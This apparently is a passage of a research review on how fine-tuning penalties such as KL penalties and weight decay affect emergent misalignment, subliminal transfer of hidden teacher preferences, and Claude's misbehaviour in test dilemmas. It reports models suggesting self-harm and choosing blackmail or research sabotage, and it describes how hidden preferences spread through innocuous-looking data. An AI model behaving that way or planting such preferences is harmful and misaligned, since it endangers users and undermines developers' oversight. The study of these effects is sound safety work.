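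### Narrow and general solutions

Fine-tuning can also change behavior far outside the training topic. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to write code with hidden security flaws and then suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

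In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why the model becomes generally misaligned instead of only learning to write bad code. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in one domain, and the general solution is also more stable. Soligo and colleagues produced a narrowly misaligned model by adding a KL penalty, but a little further training without the penalty made it generally misaligned.

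A simple example shows why a narrow change in behavior can need larger weights than a broader one. Let g be a change that applies to every prompt, and d an extra change that applies only to prompts in the training domain. The training examples require g + d = 1, but they don't determine the split between g and d. The sum of squares, g² + d², is smallest when g = d = 0.5, and at that minimum half of the new behavior appears on unrelated prompts. The purely narrow solution, g = 0 and d = 1, has twice the sum of squares.

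The division also depends on feature scale. If the model represents the training domain three times as strongly, the smallest solution has g = 0.1, so only a tenth of the change appears outside that domain.

Examples from other domains can rule out the general solution, but a penalty weakens their effect. Suppose a developer adds 5% more examples, all from other domains and with ordinary answers, and trains on the average squared error. Without a penalty, g falls to zero. A penalty of λ = 0.01 on the squared changes leaves g at 0.15, and λ = 0.1 leaves it at 0.38.

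This calculation applies to good and bad behavior alike, so a preference for small updates could also help good behavior spread. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that it does spread. They misaligned models on one of 12 combinations of topic and task, such as medical advice or financial summaries, and then retrained them on good answers from one combination. Retraining on most combinations reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero on a broad set of questions, whichever task had caused the misalignment.

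Bad behavior spread less evenly in the same study, transferring most strongly to prompts with the same task as the training data, while the topic mattered less. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data in the original model's activations. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Assuming a single change g that applies equally to every prompt is therefore too simple.

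In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules to look for a narrower solution. No schedule gave clearly better behavior on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the narrow solution is hard to reach, but changing the schedule is a much weaker intervention than penalizing the general solution directly.

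### Penalties against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to prevent the spread during training. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA separately on flawed code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table averages their results over the four datasets. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

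| Training method | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training domain | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty on changed activations | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| "Evil" direction added during training | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Prompt asking for malicious behavior during training | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
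| 5% random ordinary examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% selected ordinary examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by 92% and misalignment in the training domain by 46%. The original model gives harmful answers a low probability, so learning them raises the penalty even in the training domain. Part of the difference between these reductions may come from the cutoff of 30. If the penalty weakened the harmful behavior everywhere, answers to general questions might pass the cutoff while the more extreme answers in the training domain still failed it.

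A KL penalty also discourages changes to the model whether they are harmful or useful. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings. The model solved 30% to 38% of them after ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1% with the KL penalty. On questions in Faroese, which the model also had to learn, it scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

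The penalty on changed activations had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1.0. It may have been too weak throughout that range, so the result does not show that this kind of penalty cannot work.

Adding ordinary examples preserved what the model learned in the training domain, as we would expect from the calculation with g and d. The selected examples were those that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did, excluding refusals. In a 32-billion-parameter model, however, general misalignment was 4.5% after adding 5% of these examples, compared with 2.8% with the KL penalty and 30.3% with no defense. Each figure comes from a single run.

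### When regularization spreads a hidden preference

In the closest direct test, weight decay made an unintended behavior spread more. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, prompted a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the numbers alone and asked for its favorite animal. The student named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time when trained with a rank-1 adapter.

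They also varied the penalties. For a second experiment, they used a teacher's answers to ordinary requests. The teacher favored Catholicism, and Draganov and colleagues had removed the answers that mentioned it before releasing the rest with *Phantom Transfer* (2026). The table shows how often students expressed the teacher's preference, and the effective rank of their updates, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the change.

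| Teacher's preference | Fine-tuning and penalty | Effective rank | Preference expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | Rank-128 adapter, none | 36.6 | 0% |
| Cats | Rank-128 adapter, weight decay | 1.4 | 78% |
| Cats | Rank-128 adapter, L1 | 21.0 | 80% |
| Catholicism | Rank-256 adapter, none | 9.0 | 26% |
| Catholicism | Rank-256 adapter, weight decay | 1.1 | 52% |
| Catholicism | Full fine-tuning, none | 1,010 | 14% |
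| Catholicism | Full fine-tuning, L2-SP | 1,025 | 21% |

The ranks are consistent with the nuclear-norm result. Decay on the adapter factors reduced the update to about one direction, while L2-SP on the full weights did not reduce the update's rank and increased the preference much less. With the L1 penalty, the update had a higher effective rank, but keeping only the strongest direction in each matrix still gave a rate of 71%.

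The preference can spread even when the update spans many directions. A fully fine-tuned student trained on a million number sequences from a teacher model that preferred owls named the owl 86% of the time, and its update had an effective rank of 1,938. Feng and colleagues suggest that more distinct examples also act as a regularizer, because memorizing more examples takes a more complex solution, while a solution that captures the teacher's general pattern stays the same size.

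More complex behaviors may need more directions. One teacher model answered in French whenever a question contained a female name. Students learned this best with adapters of rank 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all with full fine-tuning. Strong weight decay could therefore help a simple preference spread but stop a more complex behavior from doing so.

Feng and colleagues used extreme weight decay, with λ from 10 to 1,000, whereas Kaczér and colleagues and Askin and colleagues both used 0.01. Feng and colleagues' settings give a total decay between 0.2 and 90 over about 450 steps at a constant learning rate. They reported the penalty strength and learning rate at which the hidden preference spread most. Their results show that heavy decay can amplify such a preference, but not that ordinary decay usually does.

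The DPO penalty had a similar effect on preference pairs chosen to convey a love of owls. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the students' preference for owls at every adapter rank and in full fine-tuning, while at 0.02 they barely acquired it. Yet a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, possibly because their training answers were openly harmful and the penalty opposed that behavior directly. A love of owls hardly changes the answers to unrelated prompts, so penalizing changes to those answers does little to prevent it.

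### What the training examples teach

The same penalty can suppress one unintended behavior and amplify another, so the choice of training examples may matter more than the strength of regularization. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training sets for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail someone or sabotage research to achieve its goal.

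Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehavior on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set with 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

A much smaller set of three million tokens worked equally well, although it did not resemble the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The advice had to be well reasoned. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

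The difference between the two kinds of training data was larger on separate automated audits. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in the audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. A model can learn to behave well in the test-like dilemmas by recognizing the type of scenario. The advice conversations lack that cue, so any improvement they produce on the tests has to come from something they share with the tests, such as the ethical reasoning.

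A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from the fine-tuning examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents describing different intended values. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would tend to preserve such differences.

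### Tests of weight decay in safety training

No published study appears to have varied weight decay during safety fine-tuning and measured reliance on surface cues. A similar study, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied decay during pretraining instead. It then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples, and scored their answers to 100 harmful prompts. Models pretrained with more than the usual decay of 0.1 generally did better, as long as the decay had not damaged pretraining.

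A model could score well on those prompts by refusing too often or by recognizing typical wording. The study also varied weight decay during fine-tuning (0, 0.1 and 1.0), but only on mathematics datasets.

The prediction that heavy decay would make a safety-trained model depend more on opening words is based on results from other classifiers. The nearest case is BERT on MultiNLI, where heavy decay during full fine-tuning made the model worse on examples that contradicted the negation shortcut, perhaps because it erased pretrained knowledge. That explanation would not apply to LoRA, because decay on the adapters leaves the pretrained weights intact. On the image benchmarks, light decay did little harm and sometimes helped.

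At usual settings, the effect of weight decay may be too small to detect. Kaczér and colleagues trained for about 340 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.0001, so a decay of 0.01 would shrink the adapter weights by less than 0.04%. A useful experiment would need total decay at least hundreds of times larger, as in the proposed reward-model test. It would also need harmful and harmless requests to begin with the same words equally often, and it should compare full fine-tuning with LoRA.
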